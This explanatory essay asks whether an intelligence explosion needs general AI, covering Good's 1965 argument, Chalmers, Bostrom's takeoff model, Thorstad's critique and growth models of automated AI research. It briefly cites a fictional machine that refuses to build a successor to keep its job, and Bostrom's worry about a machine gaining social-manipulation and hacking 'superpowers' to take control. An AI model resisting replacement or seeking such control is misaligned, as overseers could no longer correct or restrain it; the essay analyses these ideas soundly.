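# Does an intelligence explosion require general AI, and what follows if human thinking becomes obsolete?

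## What is the intelligence explosion argument, and where does "general" come into it?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in AI progress caused by AI systems helping to build better ones. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, published the best-known argument for it in 1965. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have disagreed since then about whether one could start, how fast it would run and how it would affect people.

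Much of that debate assumes that the process would begin with a general AI, one that can do, or quickly learn to do, nearly all the mental work people do. A narrow AI is strong in one field or kind of task and weak or useless outside it. Good described something even stronger than general AI, but the step that produces the explosion uses a single skill. Whether the argument needs generality is a separate question from whether people would stop being useful once machines had surpassed them. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Good drew both conclusions in one sentence.

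### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself fills only a few lines of a long monograph that is mostly about memory and meaning. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
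2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it far surpasses everybody.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine can design a better one again, and so on. This is the "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence falls far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

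The argument has a small gap before step 3, since a machine could design better than any human and still fail to improve on itself. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) fills this gap by pointing out that humans designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on their work.

Good answered two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, so the explosion does not depend on a succession of separate machines. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine with only human intelligence would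 be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, though he gave no calculation. He also thought that all this would more likely than not happen before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but his argument is conditional and does not depend on a date.

Steps 2 to 4 use only one part of Good's definition, the machine's ability to design machines. They would be unchanged if the machine could not write a sonnet, plead a case or follow a joke. The word "all" matters at step 5, where it is enough by itself to establish the step. A machine that meets the definition already surpasses every human at every intellectual activity before it has designed anything, and the explosion then widens that gap.

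An earlier version of the argument had a much weaker requirement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) started the explosion with a machine merely "good enough" to be put to work on designing a better one, but concluded that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that people would no longer need to work. Designing better machines is a much narrower ability than doing all human work, and the 1959 passage moves from one to the other in half a sentence. The stronger 1965 definition assumes the broader ability from the start.

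Good had reasons outside the argument itself to expect a broad machine. He thought it would need to be very good with ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought it quite possible that natural language is essential to scientific imagination. If so, a machine could not become a great designer without also acquiring many other abilities. This is a sensible guess about how abilities are related, but it needs evidence that the definition cannot provide.

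### Two conclusions in one sentence

The explosion claim is that AI progress would accelerate sharply once machines helped design machines. The obsolescence claim is that adding a person's thinking to a task would no longer improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

Good's 1965 text makes both weaker and stronger claims about obsolescence. Falling "far behind" is a comparison of ability, and a person can be far behind and still worth employing, as most junior accountants are. The "last invention" remark is about what people need to do, and it covers only invention. Good also raised the possibility that "the human race will become redundant", set against the chance that the machine would help humanity survive indefinitely. He asserted this full obsolescence claim less firmly than the explosion claim, for which he used the word "unquestionably".

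Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a laboratory has an AI system that can only design AI systems that are better than it is at that same task. The first version takes a year to produce its successor, the next takes six months, and the one after that takes three. Each is better than the last at chip layouts, training methods and code. None of them can teach a class, calm a frightened witness or tell when a patient is leaving something out, because nobody has gathered the data or built the tests needed to train them for it. Progress in that laboratory has exploded, but teachers, lawyers and doctors are still paid to think.

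Anyone who argues that an intelligence explosion would make human thinking obsolete has to defend a further premise, that skill at designing AI carries over to the rest of what people do. Somebody might soon set such a system to designing artificial teachers and doctors, and it might work, but predicting that it would work assumes this premise.

For the opposite case, imagine that engineers spend sixty years improving office software at a steady pace. People make every advance, and each is about as hard to find as the one before. They end up with a program that does any mental work slightly better than the best human specialist, at a hundredth of the price, and then neither they nor the program can improve it further. Progress never accelerates, yet hardly anyone can sell their thinking any more. If the program instead cost ten times as much as a specialist, Bowden's remark would apply and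 most of the specialists would keep their jobs.

The idea that machines would overtake people is also historically older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing described machines that learn and improve, but Muehlhauser credits Good's 1959 report with introducing the explosion as a distinct mechanism.

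### Three things "general" can mean

People who call an AI system general may have any of three properties in mind.

Breadth is the number and variety of tasks that a system can already do. A program with thousands of hand-written routines, for tasks such as drafting leases, reading X-rays and planning bus routes, would have breadth even if the routines shared only a menu. But it could not learn a task that nobody had written a routine for, and it would be more a collection of tools than a single system.

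Learning is the ability to pick up tasks that are new to the system. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. The method could learn new games, but each trained copy had almost no breadth because it could play only one. A small child also has hardly any skills yet, but has an enormous capacity to acquire them. Good expected to teach the first ultraintelligent machine much as one teaches a child, by rewarding and correcting it.

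Unity means that one system has all the abilities. A large hospital diagnoses, operates, keeps accounts, runs a kitchen and trains its own staff in new procedures, so it has both breadth and learning. But it lacks unity, because nobody who works there can do all of these things.

Good drew on all three without separating them. His definition refers to "all the intellectual activities", which is about breadth. Elsewhere he mentioned that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, which is about learning. He also proposed a way to test for something like this ability within a single narrow task. In ordinary chess, a program might beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap, which Good called a hollow victory. He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes "mere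 parrot learning of the openings" useless. A program that played well under those rules would still be only a chess program, but it would have shown that it could handle positions that were new to it. As for unity, Good wrote of "a machine" throughout, but he also gave it a separate electronic computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval installation.

Of these properties, the design step most plausibly requires learning, because a designer of new machines constantly meets problems that no earlier machine has posed. The case for requiring breadth is weaker, and there is hardly any case for requiring unity, since people have always designed their most complicated machines in teams.

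Present-day authors disagree on whether "general" belongs in the definition. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, targets the idea that "the general intelligence of artificial agents" will grow through repeated self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. In their account, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which in turn produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues describe this loop without mentioning general intelligence or the fate of human workers. They also allow that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman in all fields. An objection to the idea of general intelligence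 may therefore weaken the hypothesis that the philosophical critique targets without weakening Chan and colleagues' version.

### Takeoff and crossover

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People commonly use the terms more loosely and usually call a takeoff of a few months fast.

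Bostrom's model of the speed is a single equation:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better, it supplies more, and at some point it reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, beyond which further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions".

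Suppose that people put in a constant 100 units of effort a year, that the system puts in as many units as its own ability score, and that recalcitrance is a constant 10. When the score is near zero, it rises by 100 ÷ 10, or 10 points a year. Crossover comes at a score of 100, when people and machine contribute equally and the score is rising by 20 points a year. At a score of 900, the rate is 100 points a year. So crossover does not have to look dramatic. In this example, the pace has only doubled by then, and most of the acceleration comes later.

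The speed-up may also never come. If the easy improvements run out and recalcitrance doubles to 20 by the time the score reaches 100, ability rises by 10 points a year at crossover, the same rate as at the start, even though the system now does half the work of improving itself. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because he expected effort to pour in once machines reached human level, and thought recalcitrance might well fall. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt that the argument holds and locates the most disputed step in the period before crossover, when growth must either already be explosive or bring crossover within close reach.

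The guide illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5% of their working time, so the company saves 0.05% of its labour and its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to notice. The company would become close to 10% more productive only if its products also drove its employees about, fed them and organised their thoughts, and all of these products improved by 10% together.

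Crossover may also require a kind of generality, though a different kind from Good's. To reach crossover, a system has to supply most of what its own improvement requires. A rather narrow system might manage this if AI research involves only a few kinds of work, but if it involves hundreds, the system needs at least the breadth of a research laboratory. Crossover can therefore come before or after human-level general ability. A single machine with the all-round ability, speed and cost of one good engineer would bring crossover no closer than one more hire at a company of thousands would. A system that could do nearly everything in AI research but no legal work could pass crossover while most professions carried on as before.

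That order matters because it affects how much warning people would get. If an explosion requires general AI, governments and workers should see it coming, because machines would first catch up with people in one occupation after another. If it does not, the acceleration could begin inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looked much the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic found no area in which it worked with full autonomy. Chan and colleagues relate that OpenAI and Google report using AI in almost all of their technical work. The working hours of Anthropic's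 AI agents overtook those of its human staff in March 2026, according to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. That is weak evidence that Anthropic has passed crossover, because the same study found that the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a human to answer them.

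## Does the logic of the argument need general intelligence?

Good's intelligence explosion requires only one skill, designing machines, but he assumed that the first machine would have every other skill too. Chalmers addressed whether the argument logically needs those other skills by writing it out in two versions. The first refers to general intelligence in every line, while the second does not rely on the notion of intelligence at all.

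### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The first version sorts machines into three levels. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Three premises connect the levels:

1. There will be AI before long.
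2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. His timescales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. The economist Robin Hanson thought this made the conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. Three centuries at that rate would add 90 points, which would reach the level of AI+ at best.

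Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, that keeps a system from using its ability to create other systems.

Chalmers supported the first premise mainly with an argument about the brain. He took the brain to be a machine, expected people to be able to simulate it closely one day, and concluded that the simulation would behave intelligently too. The second premise requires people to build the first AI by what he called an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, but having children does not. Copying a brain in software does not qualify either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original.

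The third premise is Good's explosion. If every system can create a successor that is better by at least some fixed amount, enough steps will lead to superintelligence. Apart from one assumption, this premise is mostly definition and arithmetic. Chalmers called that assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

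Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He mentioned Alan Turing, whose design ability he thought was better than the average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers regretted that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis, and thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

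### The argument without intelligence

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that a measure developed for people applies to machines. Chalmers responded to these doubts in a section titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", which replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that when it increases, the ability to create systems that have it increases at least in proportion. H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons.

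The argument now has two premises. The first is that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that each system in the series that follows can create another with still more G. The second is that H rises whenever G rises enough. If both premises hold, G and H will rise far above human levels unless there are defeaters.

In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. Suppose programmers write a program that is 10% better at programming than they are. Since G is self-amplifying, the best program it can write is at least 10% better at programming than the best the programmers could write. The programmers' best was at least as good as the new program, because they wrote it. So the new program can write a successor at least 10% better than itself, and the successor can do the same. This argument doesn't depend on what else the programs can do.

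The chain could even start with a system far less intelligent overall than a person, provided it could design a better one. Chalmers was not sure that any such system would exist. Humans were the clearest example he knew of a system able to amplify intelligence.

This form of argument accepts almost anything as G, which is convenient but a little suspicious. When commentators objected that machines would lack understanding, Chalmers replied that one can substitute understanding for intelligence and the argument works as before. But he also passed on a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience. In the parody, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". No such explosion has occurred. Chalmers doubted that a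 teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better, and suspected that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns. The two arguments have the same logic, so the difference must come from the facts about teaching and programming.

### How much each generation has to gain

If each generation is 10% better than the last, ability after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. It passes 100 times that level at the 49th generation, since log 100 ÷ log 1.1 is about 48.3. Chalmers used a hundredfold gain as an example of what superintelligence might require. By that standard, G has to keep amplifying itself for only 49 generations.

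If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … levels off at about 1.21. Each program is better than the one before it, but none is more than about 21% better than the people who wrote the first. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh on this possibility, that a system might improve itself infinitely often while the overall change stays bounded. Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, had already raised it against Chalmers. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude the case, because each system in his sequence must beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it leaves open whether anyone can build such a sequence.

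Unlimited growth in ability would not be enough for an explosion either. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), ability grows without limit, but a hundredfold gain takes about 60 billion billion generations.

These calculations also count generations but leave out how long each one takes. At one generation a year, 49 generations would mean 49 years of steady compound growth, which few people would call an explosion. Chalmers therefore considered what happens if machines also get faster. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physics rules out this limit. But even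 if speed stops doubling after five generations, the 49th arrives in under seven years.

### From one ability to the others

The premises of the second version no longer require the first system to have general intelligence. The question of generality now applies to H. An explosion in programming ability alone would matter mostly to programmers, and Chalmers accepted that many or most of the capacities people care about do not amplify themselves and will grow explosively only if they are tied to one that does. He found such a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

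The obsolescence claim needs the argument's second premise to hold for nearly everything that people are paid to think about. Taken literally, that premise requires only that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to produce it, with no limit on how high G must be. Suppose H goes up by one point each time G is multiplied by ten, and both start at 1. This satisfies the premise, but after 49 generations in which G grows by 10% each time, G has grown a hundredfold and H has only reached 3. Getting H to 100 would take 2,392 generations. In a case like that, G would explode, but most people would barely notice the effect on H.

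The premise is false for some capacities. No amount of programming ability lets a machine predict a fair coin better than half the time. Power over the world may be a less clear case. Bostrom traced humanity's dominance to slightly better mental faculties than other animals have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replied that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had brought no such power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful.

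Chalmers strengthened the link by introducing H′ ("H prime"), the ability to create systems that have H. G need not bring H directly if it brings H′. For example, skill at design might help a designer create happy systems, even though it is unlikely to make the designer happy.

Bostrom made a similar point about power. He listed six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that field. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises the argument, a system with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills. Bostrom expected an early self-improving machine to resemble a stereotypical programmer, good at mathematics and bad with people, but warned against assuming it would stay that way.

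A machine that could build a skill would not necessarily have it yet. People have built machines with skills they lack themselves, as DeepMind's engineers did with AlphaZero, which could beat a Go champion when they could not. But Go has complete rules, and a program can check instantly who has won. A machine trying to build a good nurse would need a way to tell good nursing from bad, which means access to patients and time to see whether they recover. Better design skill might reduce the number of trials, but a trial that depends on a six-month recovery would still take six months.

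Someone also has to want the result. Chalmers uses "capacity" to mean something its holder will exercise if sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. A company that earns its money from chip design may never spend computing time on a machine therapist. Bostrom left open whether a system could have only some of the superpowers for long.

When somebody builds the new skill, it may end up in a different system. Chalmers allowed for this by speaking of "a line of offshoots" beside the main line of descent. A teacher loses work whether the replacement is the original machine or an offshoot, but the difference matters a great deal for Bostrom's worry about a single machine taking control, because that machine would need either the skills itself or reliable control of the systems that had them.

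### Where the chain can break

Chalmers summarized his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". On this account, one obstacle to a singularity would be a weak correlation between G and the capacities people care about. He called the extent of the correlation an open question, but suspected that G would be correlated with enough of those capacities to make any explosion interesting.

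Structural obstacles would leave nothing to amplify. Human minds might be close to the best possible, people might be unable to create anything smarter than themselves, or each gain might be smaller than the last. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit, and he considered shrinking gains the most serious of these worries. He also considered that a design might reach a point where every small change makes it worse, but replied that a designer who understands the problem can sometimes jump to a quite different design, while evolution has to go step by step.

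Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Resources may run out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature, or people may decide not to go on. Chalmers considered a lack of will, or active prevention, the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. He had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might block such research. They thought not, because blocking it would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

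### Thorstad's case against the growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the structural part of the argument. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human general intelligence, but denies that they would then improve by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. He thinks such growth would be so extraordinary that those who defend the claim need to provide exceptionally strong evidence.

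His main reason is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are taken. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more money and people into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. This enormous growth in effort also undermines Bostrom's inference that improvement gets easier as systems get better, because he assumed that effort had stayed roughly constant while machines doubled in capacity every 18 months.

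Thorstad adds that one slow component can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the process becomes at most ten times faster. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, and new chip factories cost billions.

The drug and chip figures are good evidence that research gets harder, but they come from fields in which the products did little of the research. In an AI research loop, better AI adds to the research workforce, and the loop can speed up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore identifies the returns on reinvested thinking as the key issue. Researchers have tried to estimate these returns with growth models of AI research.

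Another answer, from Chalmers in 2012, is that even if machines came close to the best possible methods of thinking, they could still gain from speed and numbers. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, achieved in five years. With the same number of minds, that would mean working about 158 million times faster. The bottleneck objection applies to this example, because the Manhattan Project required enriching uranium as well as thinking.

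Thorstad is most persuasive on the proportionality thesis. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his case cannot show that gains will stay proportionate for dozens of generations. Using him as an example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

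Chalmers's second version avoids this slide because it can refer to design ability throughout. Dropping general intelligence makes the argument easier to state but leaves it with less historical support. If G is design ability, the example has to show that a better designer produced a machine that was itself a better designer, and as Thorstad points out, it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

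Thorstad's case is weaker against a small explosion than a large one. He concedes that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which evaluates the philosophers' criticism, similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety in a short time. Compressing several years of AI progress into one would satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition, and it would not require a thousandfold gain in anything.

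### One quantity or several

Measuring how fast general intelligence grows requires a way to measure general intelligence, which is hard. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) criticizes Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a way that can be quantified, although his growth model depends on quantifying it. Thorstad illustrates the problem with transistor counts, which rose from 3,500 on the best chips in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad argues that anyone who believes this should explain what it means. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

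The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. Elo points measure players' strength, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had noticed that this problem is general. For any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. "10% better at programming" has a definite meaning only relative to something outside the scale, such as the hours a skilled person would need for the same work.

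The philosopher Daniel Dennett suspected that any measure people devise will be too centred on people. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. That is a fair defence of H, but it gives no reason to think that the thing measured is self-amplifying, as G must be.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, presents the worry as a dilemma for Bostrom. If intelligence means the whole range of human mental abilities, it includes the ability to build AI, but it isn't a single quantity that can grow exponentially. If it means one measurable quantity, that quantity can grow, but a machine could have plenty of it and still be useless at building AI. A reader commented that an AI could improve several abilities at once. Chalmers's framework also allows this, because two capacities can amplify each other jointly where neither would do so alone.

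An explosion therefore needs every ability that AI research requires, but not a single quantity called intelligence. The missing ability may be the hardest to supply. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey published in July, describes a sceptical view that research taste and the choice of problems are the likeliest drivers of a takeoff, and that current systems lack both. According to the survey, none of the sceptical results limits what machines can achieve through bounded self-improvement while people provide the direction. In a laboratory that works this way, the staff and the machines together have the self-amplifying capacity. Chalmers defined G for cognitive systems in general, and his argument does not require such a system to consist only of software.

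## Could AI that is good only at AI research start an intelligence explosion?

Chalmers's argument needs an ability that amplifies itself, and skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a system with a broader job, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which he thought could transform the world without being general AI. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a narrower starting point, systems that can do the work of any remote researcher or engineer at a leading AI company and need no other skills. Such systems are narrow only if AI research is itself a narrow kind of work, but the feedback loop runs the same way in either case.

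### More researchers from the same chips

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by improving its software, which here means everything except the hardware, including the training data, the learning method and the tools a system can use. Eth and Davidson hold the hardware constant and ask whether better software alone could cause an explosion. Holding hardware constant leaves out the slowest part of the process. New chips need years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out, while a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately.

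The loop begins when automated researchers make their own software more efficient, so that each copy needs less computing power. The same chips can then run more copies, which find further improvements that allow still more copies.

This workforce would be large from the start, because training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands, and in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson puts the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations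 in "double digits".

These figures rest on the assumption that an AI system as good as a top researcher needs no more computation to run than present systems do. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts, at least until the software improved.

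A bigger workforce speeds up research, but it doesn't guarantee that research will keep accelerating. Thorstad's figures on drugs and chips show how much harder it can get to find new ideas. Eth and Davidson illustrate both effects with a toy model. One automated researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows with each doubling.

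Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. The pair finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on whether the work needed for each one grows more slowly or more quickly than the workforce.

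### The equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the loop as a single equation, based on a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research labour it supplies per unit of computing power.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- C is the computing power that runs the automated researchers, so CA is the total amount of research labour.
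- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of the extra effort goes into duplicated work and coordination. Ord takes λ to be at most 1.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they get no harder. If β and λ are both 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much research as the last.

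When C is fixed, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ is greater than β and longer if λ is less than β.

Here are two cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | 1.41 times | 2.38 times |
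| Time needed for each doubling, relative to the last | 0.71 times | 1.19 times |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 17 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.5 months | 57 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 40 months | 25 years |

A modest change in β, which measures how fast ideas run out, can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If β is 0.5, software efficiency doubles infinitely many times within about 41 months. If β is 1.25, software still becomes a thousand times more efficient, but each step takes longer than the last.

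Papers on this subject don't all define r the same way, so comparing them requires checking each definition. Ord defines r as 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but other values usually differ. In the table's accelerating case, r is 1.5 by Ord's definition and 2 by Chan and colleagues' definition. In the slowing case, the values are 0.75 and 0.8, respectively.

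The ratio λ/β also doesn't determine how quickly the loop speeds up. If λ is 1.4 and β is 1, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.4, but each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. From here on, r means λ/β.

### What past research suggests

No fully automated laboratory exists in which to measure r, so researchers compare how fast AI software improved in the past with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, above the threshold in every subfield. But the 90% intervals begin at 0.73, 0.38 and 1.07, so the data are compatible with a fizzle in two of the three subfields.

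Eth and Davidson relied on older estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which vary more. The central values were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson gave the image recognition figure the most weight because it came from the field closest to current AI.

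Chan and colleagues convert the newer estimates into a forecast. Averaging across the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which means each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. Progress would be ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. The forecast assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress.

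A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, while Ord's version of the equation allows at most twice as fast. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, and the forecast acceleration disappears. But lowering λ alone may be too harsh a correction, because comparing growth in software with growth in the workforce mostly reveals the ratio of λ to β rather than either number. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio is kept, β falls to about 0.72, and the pace becomes ten times faster after about 23 months. The forecast therefore depends far more on the ratio than on λ itself.

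The ratio is also open to doubt. Researchers had more computing power every year over the period the data cover, and some of the gains credited to software may have been possible only because of it. The transformer, the design behind current language models, for example, improves large systems much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing, and the software loop assumes a fixed supply. The estimates also measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, which could bias them in either direction. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make r too low.

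Progress could still be fast below the threshold. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that the arrival of so many automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were only 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling would take longer than the last, all five would be complete in about ten months, compared with two and a half years at the 2025 pace. That comes close to an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

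### Experiments need chips too

Ord's equation counts only the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, but a real laboratory also needs computing power for their experiments. If a new training method needs a large test before anyone can tell whether it works, a million extra researchers will mostly be waiting for the same chips.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed. They cite a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu, whose limited data suggest that an explosion driven only by software is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions.

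Eth and Davidson are hopeful because better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments need. But this helps only if researchers can keep learning from experiments that are no more ambitious than before. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 useful experiments a year, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. If experiments like last year's are still informative, the company can now run 200 a year. If useful experiments have to be twice as ambitious because the best systems have also advanced, it can still run only 100. It would have twice as many automated researchers to choose and interpret them, which might help a lot or hardly at all.

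*Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training or running AI. METR still could not rule out a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's forecast in *When AI builds itself* also depends on computing power. With enough of it, the present trend leads to a system that can develop its successor autonomously, but Anthropic does not consider this inevitable.

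### How long one trip round the loop takes

The 41-month limit in the accelerating case comes from treating improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain helping at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before the system can contribute. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether progress can approach infinity by a particular date.

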